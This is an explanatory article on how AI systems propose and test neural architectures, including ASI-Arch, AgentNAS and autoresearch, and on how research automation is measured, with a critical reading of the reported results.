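# AI systems that propose new architectures, the engineers who build them, and how research acceleration is measured

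## Who does what between an idea and a trained model

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development. Language models now suggest changes to the design of other models, write code to test those changes, run the tests and summarise the results. Which parts of this work a company automates, and how much of it, affects how fast AI improves and how much of the process people still direct.

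### Architectures, training runs and baselines

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The network's architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order, and how they connect. Almost all large language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture from 2017, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Some layers process each token separately, while attention layers add information from earlier tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a "query", compares it with the "keys" of all earlier tokens, and mixes in information from the ones that match best. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, doubling the length of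 a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Many proposed architectures are designed to avoid this growth.

An architecture does nothing useful until a training run has set its parameters. Software repeatedly feeds the network text, measures how badly the network predicts each next token (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, describes one such run in detail in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The run took about 30 days on 384 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Further training then teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

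Theory is a poor guide to which architecture will work better, so researchers experiment. They start with a baseline, which is an existing design that works, then change one thing and train both versions under the same conditions. If they changed two things at once, they couldn't tell which one mattered. They also have to watch the parameter count, because a new layer that adds parameters may perform better only because it makes the model bigger. Strictly speaking, an ablation removes one part of a design to see what the part contributed, but model builders use the word for almost any comparison that varies a single thing. Under the discipline Hugging Face calls "derisking", a change goes into the design only if a test has found that it improves the model, or makes it faster or more stable without an unacceptable loss of quality.

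Most tests run on small models because they need less compute. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs a day and a half. The main SmolLM3 run used as much compute as about 900 of these. In Hugging Face's experience, changes that harm a small model also harm a large one, but improvements may not carry over. Only longer tests on larger models can show whether they do.

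Small tests can together use a lot of computing. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, and together with debugging they used 58 per cent as many GPU-hours as the main run. At large companies, final runs take a smaller share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of the research computing budget at OpenAI in 2024 and, for periods around 2025, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The estimates depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation, and the rest of the spending includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Even so, a count of final training runs would miss most of what these companies spend on research computing.

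### A new attention layer, step by step

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that most of a long document is irrelevant to any given token in it. She proposes an attention layer that first picks a few promising blocks of earlier text and then attends only to those. This example is hypothetical, but MiniMax has tried several attention layers with the same aim and rejected some before it released a model with one.

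At the idea stage, the layer is an untested proposal, and it may address the wrong problem. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led pretraining of MiniMax's M2 model, argues that attention that needs less computing power is worth pursuing because computing power is limited, but that a team hoping to get the same quality from less training text should try something else.

Implementation turns the proposal into code that trains correctly, runs fast enough and works at the intended size. It involves design as well as coding, because her one-sentence idea leaves a lot open. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one such gap when they built a similar layer in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. Picking the top few blocks is an all-or-nothing choice, so the ordinary training signal cannot pass back through it, and the part of the layer that does the picking would never learn. They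 gave that part its own loss, which trains it to match the main part's attention pattern, and stopped this loss from altering the rest of the model. They also ran full attention for the first few iterations to avoid random early picks, and made the layer always keep the block around the current token.

Code can also be wrong without crashing. Hugging Face reports that a subtle bug in the code that split SmolLM3 across GPUs damaged the model's training. A similar bug in a new layer can make a good idea look like a bad one.

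**The small test.** The engineer then trains two small models, one with the new layer and one without. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared two models of 1.7 billion parameters over 3.5 trillion tokens, with identical training settings but an extra gate in the attention layers of one. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, tested each change separately at 1.5 billion parameters, then merged the successful ones into a model of 3 billion, which reached the baseline's loss with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. The merged run is needed because changes that help individually can interfere with each other.

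The usual problem here is measurement. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a model that ignores most of a document may still have a low loss because it predicts ordinary sentences well. The damage would show up in the few tasks that depend on a detail from much earlier in the text, and small models are often too weak at hard tasks for a test to show any difference.

**The larger test.** MiniMax found this out at some expense. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), an earlier model that mixed cheap and full attention seemed to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of the day, and then at larger scale it had clear deficits in reasoning that takes several steps. For M2, with 230 billion parameters, the team tried "sliding window" attention, in which some of the attention covers only a recent stretch of text. Some of the scores after pretraining:

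| Test | Full attention | With sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Word extraction from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Word extraction from 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation from material in the prompt (MTOB, one direction) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Anyone who stopped after the first three rows would have adopted the window. The result is limited, though, because MiniMax added the window to a model that had already trained with full attention. Sun thinks the patterns a model uses to retrieve distant text form early and are hard to change later, so a model trained with the window from the start might have done better.

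Larger tests also have to catch instability, the sudden failures of learning that can ruin a long run. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes setting the learning rate, the size of each nudge to the parameters, at multiples of its best value so that instability would appear within a moderate compute budget. It too reports designs that looked equal in pretraining but differed in later evaluation. The tightest bottleneck it names is evaluation throughput, because the team lacks a medium-sized test that takes little compute and predicts how designs will rank after full training.

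**The speed work.** In theory, her layer does far less arithmetic than the baseline. Full attention takes about 2·H·d·N² operations for a text of N tokens, where H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) and d is the width of each. The layer of Lai and colleagues takes h·e·N² + 4·H·d·N·k·B. The first term covers the operations for picking blocks of tokens, which still grow with the square of the text's length but use fewer heads (h of them, each of width e). The second covers attending to the k chosen blocks of B tokens each. With k at 16 and B at 128, each token attends to at most 2,048 others, however long the text.

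At a million tokens the count falls by a factor of 28.4. Measured time fell by less, 14.2 times for processing a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text. Even these gains required the team to write its own GPU kernels, the low-level programs that fix the order in which a chip fetches and multiplies numbers. Processing the text token by token would mean fetching 16 blocks for every token, and the chip would mostly be waiting for data. The team's kernel instead loads each block once and gathers all the tokens that selected it. Nearly every token selects the opening block, so the team also had to split the work on frequently selected blocks across the chip. An idea can pass every test of quality and still fail at this stage because nobody has made it fast. Sun lists further obstacles for another family of efficient attention methods, including sensitivity to low-precision arithmetic and the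 difficulty of reusing stored results between requests.

**The main training run.** Somebody then has to decide whether to include the layer. Mistakes are now very expensive, and some faults only show up at full size or late in training. Hugging Face, for example, restarted its main run after a trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that the companies with the largest runs may stick to proven recipes because of these risks. This is a plausible guess about incentives, not a measurement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that a failure at any step of the whole path can hold up the rest.

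MiniMax kept full attention in M2. It later tested the block-picking layer in a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, found that quality matched the baseline, and released its M3 model with the layer. Both this layer and the sliding window were meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts. The block-picking layer, which came later, took a good deal of training and kernel work, and it let the model learn which blocks to attend to.

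### Six phases of research work

The path above follows a single idea. Measuring how much of AI research machines do requires a list of the kinds of work that all such ideas need. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is a first attempt at one. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation, but it describes a computer scientist's work too vaguely to be useful here. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore compiled more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories. The wording in the middle column follows OpenAI, which has since applied the list to its own usage data.

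| Phase | Work it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Backing the attention layer over other ideas; carrying on after a mixed test |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The block-picking rule; the plan of the tests |
| Build | Code and datasets | The layer, its extra loss, its kernels |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Launching the tests and catching crashes |
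| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why scores drop on long texts |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Making the case to those who set the main recipe |

One idea goes through the same phase several times, and "Decide" is repeated after every test. The three authors also rate how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. The authors call these ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI notes that posts in this newsletter represent their authors' views, not the organisation's. The authors also point out a deeper limit: the list describes how people do research now, so a count of automated tasks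 would miss any progress AI systems make in ways that don't resemble human research.

### Three divisions of labour

People can propose ideas while AI implements them. The researcher thinks of the block-picking layer, and an agent writes it, launches the test and drafts the kernels. An agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes work at the company roughly this way: "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate" them much faster than before.

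AI can also propose ideas that people implement. In that case, a model suggests the block-picking rule, and engineers spend the following months on the missing loss, the kernels and the large tests. People in the field did not expect this arrangement, though it is a familiar picture of AI. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than generating ideas. Anthropic's account is consistent with this view, but Anthropic sells the agents in question.

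In other cases, people choose the problem, baseline, data, budget and score, and an AI system then proposes changes, codes them and tests them by itself. ASI-Arch, a system that generates and tests new attention designs, works this way. Anthropic took the same approach to an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the question and wrote the scoring rules, and a set of AI agents designed every experiment, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Automatic scoring lets these systems run unattended, but it also limits which problems they can detect. For example, MiniMax's sliding-window attention would have looked like a success if it had been scored only on short texts.

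None of these arrangements is yet a system improving itself. A system improves itself when its output makes it or its successor more capable. This is recursive if each improved system also produces the next improvement without people doing essential steps. Anthropic writes that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, and at OpenAI people still set the research priorities and decide which systems to scale up. Whether anything short of recursion counts as self-improvement has to be argued case by case. If an agent writes the block-picking layer, we would need to know whether its successor was trained with that layer, whether the layer made the successor better, and who decided to use it. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model edits its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and calls this an early step toward "self-evolution". Better instructions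 may well make the whole system more capable, but editing them does not change the model's parameters.

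## AI systems that propose architectures

A system can propose only the designs in its search space, which is the set of designs it can express. What "proposing" means depends on who defines that space. If people specify the permitted parts and the ways to connect them, the system chooses among the combinations they allowed. If a language model writes the network's code, it can produce designs that nobody listed, though people still decide which code it may change, which design it starts from and how a program scores the result. Most systems fall between these two cases.

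### Neural architecture search

Software was choosing from menus well before language models could write usable code. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained a small network, the controller, to design image classifiers. For each layer, the controller picked values such as the size and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across an image) from short lists that Zoph and Le had drawn up. Their software then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy R on images held back from training. That accuracy served as the reward in an update to the controller's parameters θ:

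θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∇ log p(choices)

Here p(choices) is the probability the controller gave the design, b is a running average of earlier accuracies, and α sets the step size. The update makes a design's choices more likely if its accuracy is above the average and less likely if it is below.

The resulting networks were competitive with good human designs of the time, but the search had to train a new network from scratch to evaluate each candidate. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them in one search, with up to 800 GPUs running at once. Later methods needed less computation, often because they trained one large network and treated each candidate as a part of it, but people still specified the design options each search could choose from.

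The obvious control for a search like this is to pick designs at random. NAS-Bench-201, a standard test bed, makes the comparison easy. A candidate there is a small block with six connections, each of which carries one of five operations, so there are only 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, collect test accuracies (in per cent) on three image datasets for methods that each tried 500 designs:

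| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Evolution | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Best design in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| ResNet, a human design | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |

In every comparison, the two more sophisticated methods differ from random search by less than random search varies between runs. Some methods that share parameters between candidates did far worse than picking candidates at random. DARTS, a well-known example, reached 54.30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

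Random search does well here because the search space is small and most of the designs in it are decent. A sample of 500 random designs has a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one from the top one per cent. The people who defined the space had already done much of the design work. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites several studies that found the choice of search space to matter at least as much as the choice of search algorithm. Language models are interesting in this field mainly because they might define the search space.

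### ASI-Arch, from a prompt to a trained layer

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) aimed to find new architectures without choosing from a predefined set of options. In their system, ASI-Arch, language models write new attention layers as code, train them and use the results to write more.

The starting point was DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix S, and updates it at each token, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. DeltaNet's update is

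Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

where kₜ is the token's key, vₜ is the value to store under that key, and βₜ sets how strongly to write. The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the memory already holds under that key, so the layer writes only the correction. Researchers had designed DeltaNet and, in separate work, found a way to train it efficiently on GPUs. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, also lets old entries fade. Mamba2 comes from a related family called state-space models.

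ASI-Arch runs three modules in a loop. The Researcher module writes the proposals. It keeps a pool of the 50 best designs so far, draws one of the top ten at random as the parent, and draws four more from the rest as examples. A language model writes a new summary of their histories each time so that the wording varies. Liu and colleagues have one agent write both the motivation for a change and the code, because a separate coding agent, given only a short description, tends to build something else. Before any training, another model compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. Further checks reject code whose computation grows faster than the square of the text's length, or that gives the network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

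The **Engineer** module trains and tests the design. If the code crashes, the error log goes back to the agent, which has to fix its own code. The module also stops runs that take two or three times as long as others.

The **Analyzer** module writes up the result. It compares the design's scores with those of its parent and siblings to estimate what each component contributed. This requires no extra experiments, but related designs may differ in several ways at once, whereas a proper ablation isolates one change at a time. The module then searches a "cognition base" for remedies to the weaknesses it has found. This is a set of notes that a language model extracted from nearly 100 human-written papers on linear attention.

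Liu and colleagues' prompts give the agents less freedom than the description suggests. A new layer has to accept the same inputs and return the same outputs as DeltaNet, keep its width and number of heads, process text in chunks, and keep the class name "DeltaNet". Within those limits, the agents can put almost anything inside the layer.

### How the system scores a design

Selection depends on a single number:

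Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark scores. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps no improvement to 0.5 and levels off towards 1, so small gains count and one extreme result can't dominate. The third term is a score from another language model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 1 to 10, Liu and colleagues fixed DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. This score is based on novelty, complexity and efficiency, and also on measured performance, which therefore counts twice.

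A language model's rating makes up a third of the fitness score. Raising that rating from 5 to 10 adds about 0.17 to the total, roughly as much as the largest possible improvement in loss. Liu and colleagues included the judge to discourage reward hacking, where a system raises its score without producing a better design. Reward hacking is a sensible concern, but a judge can also give a high rating to a design that merely sounds good.

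As a cruder safeguard, the system also discards any design whose loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has access to the answers it is meant to predict. At this scale that assumption is nearly always right, but the rule would also discard a real breakthrough.

### From 1,773 experiments to five designs

| Designs | How they got this far |
|---|---|
| 1,773 | Experiments with models of about 20 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens |
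| 1,350 | Beat DeltaNet on loss and benchmarks at that size |
| about 150 | Went on to models of 340 million parameters |
| 105 | Counted as state of the art at the larger size |
| 5 | Entered the final comparison, after training on 15 billion tokens |

The July 2025 version of the paper reports about 400 designs for the middle step, 106 for the next, and about 20,000 GPU-hours for the whole search.

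The first filter passed three quarters of all experiments, so it was lenient. It was also noisy, because each benchmark used only 500 questions. With seven benchmarks and accuracies near 37 per cent, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points on the average score. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this error somewhat, but Gated DeltaNet, an established improvement on DeltaNet, scored only 0.37 points higher at this size.

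The ranking changed a lot with scale. HyenaMAFR scored highest among the smallest models, 4.5 points above DeltaNet, but more than half of the listed designs beat it at 340 million parameters. The best design at that size, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had been only 0.8 points above DeltaNet among the smallest models. Hugging Face's warning that improvements in small models may not carry over to larger ones also applies to designs proposed by AI.

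The original list of 106 successes wrongly included SpectralContextMixer, which had a higher loss than DeltaNet in the small test (5.15 against 4.57) and a lower benchmark score. The later version leaves it out and lists 105.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the number of successful designs against GPU-hours, found a straight line, and called it the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery. But a system that learned nothing from its earlier experiments would produce a straight line too, because if every experiment has the same chance p of meeting a fixed standard, N experiments will yield about pN successes. A rising success rate, or a best design that keeps improving as the search goes on, would be better evidence of accelerating discovery.

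### How large is the gain?

In the later version's final comparison, the best of the five machine-designed finalists averages 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, a leading human design, is 0.34 points above DeltaNet, so the best finalist's improvement on this measure is almost three times as large. The weakest finalist is 0.07 points ahead, which is no measurable difference.

The comparison trains every model on the same amount of text, but the finalists train about 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and use more memory. In the time DeltaNet needs for its 15 billion tokens, a finalist would process roughly 10 to 13 billion. For anyone paying for the GPUs, a fairer test would give DeltaNet the extra hours or use them to train a larger DeltaNet. Linear attention is meant to save computation, so the lack of such a test is a serious gap in the evidence.

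Single benchmarks also have too much influence on the average. The worst offender is BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. In the later version it moves Gated DeltaNet's average by about half a point, which is more than Mamba2's whole lead over DeltaNet. The July 2025 results, for models of 340 million parameters, allow a direct check:

| Model | Average of 8 benchmarks | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
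| DeltaNet | 46.54 | 45.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.32 | 45.50 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 46.21 |
| PathGateFusionNet (best finalist) | 48.51 | 46.79 |

Without BoolQ, the best finalist's lead over DeltaNet falls from 1.97 points to 1.07, and Gated DeltaNet scores below DeltaNet, the design it was meant to improve. DeltaNet got 52 per cent on BoolQ and the others got about 60. Answering "yes" every time would get about 62, so these differences probably don't reflect any understanding of the questions.

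The usual remedy is to train each model several times from different random starting points and report the spread. Liu and colleagues report no such repeats for the finalists. They did run the search twice more, for 120 results each, and the best fitness was 2.52 in one run and 2.43 in the other (before division by three), so the search behaves similarly from one run to the next. But that fitness includes the judge's mark, and it does not show how much of a 0.97-point lead would remain after retraining.

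Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, provides better evidence for the finalists in the July results. It is calculated from every token and is usually steadier than a benchmark average. On Wikipedia text, all five finalists had perplexities between 26.4 and 26.8, against 27.4 for DeltaNet and 27.1 for Mamba2. All five also had lower perplexities than both models on a second text collection. Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results, so ASI-Arch probably did find layers that learn slightly more from the same text, though they use more compute per token.

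It is unclear how much of that lead would remain with more training. FusionGatedFIRNet, one of the finalists, was 2.86 points ahead of DeltaNet after 1 billion tokens and 1.58 ahead on the same seven benchmarks after 15 billion, while commercial language models train on trillions.

### Original ideas and borrowed ones

Liu and colleagues also traced whether the design ideas came from the human literature, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or neither. They counted ideas from neither source as original, and these made up only 6.6 per cent of the ideas in the best group of designs.

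Each finalist adds paths beside DeltaNet's memory, such as a direct copy of the input or a convolution (a weighted mix of nearby tokens), and a gate that decides how much of each path to use. PathGateFusionNet splits this decision into two stages, first between copying and context, then among short-range, long-range and memory paths. FusionGatedFIRNet replaces a gate whose weights must add up to one with independent gates, so a token can draw fully on local and distant information at once. HierGateNet guarantees each path a minimum share. Researchers already knew all of these techniques.

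People also recombine known parts, and the results can be useful. But the figure fits badly with the paper's original title, which refers to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo became famous for move 37 of a game in 2016, which professionals at first took for a mistake. Liu and colleagues called their system the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared its designs to that move, but an extra gate on a linear attention layer would not have surprised anyone who works on linear attention.

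The later version has a different title and reports broader tests. Its largest models have 1.3 billion parameters, and the best margin over DeltaNet in the final comparison is about half what it was in July 2025. The margin over Mamba2 hardly changed, at 0.63 points compared with 0.67 before. The new version also includes variants of three other human designs. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points, HGRN2 gained 0.14, and GLA, which started as much the weakest of the three, gained 2.05.

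*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general loop from an overlapping team, but it appears to report the same discovery as the first system. Its account of architecture design lists 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates, 105 successful designs and a best gain of 0.97 points. Two independent searches would not produce the same four numbers, so the two reports describe one result and not a replication.

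ASI-Evolve's new contributions are outside architecture. Xu and colleagues used the loop to select training data, which raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and to design reinforcement learning algorithms, where its best results on three mathematics tests were 5 to 12.5 points above those of an established method. They also found that notes from human research papers sped up early progress, while the rule for choosing which past designs to build on had more effect on whether the search kept improving.

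### Who should design and who should search?

ASI-Arch uses language models both to propose ideas and to develop them. Two other groups split this work between a language model and a conventional search algorithm. One used the language model to propose ideas and the search algorithm to develop them, and the other did the reverse.

In AgentNAS, the system of Jeong and colleagues, the language model does the broad design. It proposes up to 160 complete networks, using the scores of earlier ones after shortened training to guide later proposals. It then divides the best network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each, which gives at most 8²⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁸). A conventional evolutionary search then tests up to 160 of these. An earlier attempt that gave every operation its own slot produced about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to search usefully.

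AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from medical signals to satellite images. The language model's first design beat the best published result on 10 of them. The search stage helped most on a task with images projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent. It made the result slightly worse on two tasks. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model's designs improve quickly and then stall, but that a search started from that point still finds gains. The main results come from one run per task.

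The researchers also tested whether the model was just remembering the literature. On seven of the tasks, they hid the subject and told the model only the shape of the data, the loss and whether a higher or lower score was better, although it could inspect the data by running code. It identified the subject of only one. AgentNAS won three of these seven tasks and eight of the other ten. Since the tasks differ in other ways too, the drop is only a hint that memory helps. The three wins were on the tasks that the benchmark's creators had classed as nearly impossible for an expert to design for from domain knowledge, which counts against memory as the whole explanation.

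Yoshimura and colleagues argue that language models keep repeating designs from their training data and often produce code that does not run. In their system, LLMasTool, an algorithm therefore decides the broad direction of each change, such as swapping or inserting a module, and the language model only settles the details. A program collects the modules automatically from existing code. The algorithm counts the successes and failures of each type of change and favours the types that have worked, with some randomness so that it does not settle on them too early.

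Yoshimura and colleagues report improvements of 0.69, 1.83 and 2.68 percentage points over earlier search methods on the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets. Some of those methods already find designs almost as good as the best in the benchmark's fixed set, so most of the gain must have come from searching outside that set. The system also found better designs when it relied less on the language model's preferences. In both studies, a language model working alone soon repeated itself, but the results do not settle which half of the job it should do.

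Producing code that runs is itself difficult. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, 2025) describes Genesys, which uses a form of evolution to assemble language models from smaller units. This raised the share of successful designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a model directly for a complete design. Of 1,162 new designs, the best outperformed known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks.

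Some recent systems work without a starting design. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) begins with an empty tree and adds each new network as a child of an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, it rates each network by the average score of the best fraction of the group containing that network and its descendants, so a weak network with strong descendants can still be extended. The system's designs reached an error of 2.05 per cent on CIFAR-10, lower than the other automated methods in the comparison, and 15.09 per cent on CIFAR-100.

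Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, give their system a research direction in words and let it form hypotheses about what will work. Each hypothesis starts with a confidence c of 0.5. Supporting evidence of strength w raises c by ηw(1 − c) and contrary evidence lowers it by ηwc, where η sets how fast confidence changes. The confidence scores became better at predicting results as evidence built up. The best design's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.91 to 94.11 per cent, but the first network barely worked, since random guessing among the ten classes gets 10 per cent. A more informative comparison is with small human-designed networks, which the final design roughly matches or beats with fewer parameters.

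### Agents that edit the whole training script

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent edit an entire training script rather than only the architecture. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes how it works. The agent changes the script, trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and reads a single score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

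The score is bits per byte, the number of bits the model needs to predict a held-out text divided by the text's length in bytes. Counting by bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes how the script splits text into tokens. Fixing the training time instead of the amount of text also removes the problem with ASI-Arch's final comparison, because a slower architecture trains on fewer tokens, which counts against it in the score.

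The method has other weaknesses. Five-minute runs favour changes that speed up early learning, but these may be useless or harmful in a month-long run. An agent that always returns to the best version will also discard changes that would help only in combination with another change, which is why EvoTreeNAD keeps its weaker branches. And at 12 experiments an hour, the agent makes about a hundred attempts overnight on the same validation text, so some of the improvements it keeps will be due to luck.

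Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, examined a much longer campaign to see whether agents search for architectures or only adjust settings such as the learning rate. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam video and completed 10,469 experiments. The agents specified each system by filling in a configuration file and wrote no new layers. They could choose from six pretrained vision models, five ways of processing frames over time, four ways of pooling the results, three losses and 300 combinations of training settings, for 108,000 possible configurations.

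Li's main finding is that architecture explains 94 per cent of the variation in scores, which Li takes as evidence of genuine architecture search. But the figure mostly reflects that some of the available combinations were far better than others, whoever picked them. It also depends on the agents having tried some combinations much more often than others, and it falls to 50 per cent with ten experiments from each group. The choice that mattered was which of six vision models to use. Among experiments with the best one, the choice of how to process frames over time explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation.

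After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision was 0.985, against 0.965 for configurations drawn at random. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking real collisions above false alarms. Both values are higher than the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best result of the whole campaign, so only their order is worth relying on. The best random configurations used the same vision model as the agents' best.

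Four software faults shaped the campaign more than any proposal did. The most serious, an error in the data splits, caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on a contaminated test set. Another made the program ignore the agents' choice of loss, and a third made it ignore their choice of pooling. The agents were good at repairing crashes, and 52 of their 64 fixes worked the first time. But these faults caused no crashes, so the agents kept proposing changes that had no effect until people found the cause. According to Li, most of the improvement over the full campaign came from the repairs. This admission is more persuasive than the headline claim because Li works on Orze, the tool that ran the experiments.

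After the repairs, the agents went beyond the preset options and proposed combining three vision models in one system. They generated more than 50 versions, and the best ranked tenth.

### What people still supplied

| System | What the software could propose | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Combinations from a fixed menu | Menu, data, score |
| ASI-Arch | Any code inside one layer | DeltaNet, about 100 papers, layer interface, fitness formula |
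| AgentNAS | Whole networks, then its own menu | Tasks, data, metrics, computing limits |
| LLMasTool | Rearrangements of existing modules | Starting network, source code, score |
| EvoTreeNAD | Whole networks | Task, data, evaluator |
| Koo and colleagues' system | Whole networks | Research direction, task, data |
| autoresearch | Changes to a training script | Starting script, data, time limit, score |
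| Li's agents | Mostly combinations from a menu | Menu, data, score, repairs to the test code |

Some of these contributions are easy to replace. AgentNAS generates its own list of design options, and two of the systems need no starting design. For ASI-Arch, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose the literature instead of people. After 120 results, the best fitness was 2.55, compared with 2.52 with the human selection. Their two repeat runs differed by more than that.

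The choice of baseline is harder to delegate to the system, because it determines how good a proposal looks. In the July 2025 results, ASI-Arch's best finalist beat DeltaNet by 1.97 points but Mamba2 by only 0.67. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, 2026) reports designs that match or surpass "hand-designed baselines", and the strength of that result also depends on which baselines were used.

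For each of these systems, a person chose the goal, such as improving linear attention or detecting dashcam collisions, and wrote a program to measure success. ASI-Arch's score had no separate term for training time, only the judge's assessment of efficiency, and its finalists turned out to be slow.

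## Whether proposed ideas survive being built

ASI-Arch could train every design it proposed because its test models were tiny. Most research ideas take more work to test, so someone first reads a description and decides whether the idea deserves weeks of work. Whether an idea gets tested then depends on how good it looks in the description, which may have little to do with how well it works.

Language models have been unreliable at predicting whether proposed ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas with known results and asked models which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up papers. A system the team built for the task reached 63.6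 per cent in one test, where guessing would get 50. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other tests in which models did beat chance. But it also notes that many of the ideas agents propose bring no improvement, and that testing these ideas takes up a large share of the computing time.

### Forty-three ideas, built and reviewed

Human experts could judge the ideas instead. A team at Stanford collected research ideas from experts and from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who read only the descriptions scored the AI ideas higher, especially for novelty. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited researchers to build the ideas.

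Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to phrase and sequence instructions to a language model, for purposes such as reducing bias or catching factual errors. Participants had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. The 43 who finished built 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and spent an average of 103 hours each. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews.

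| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
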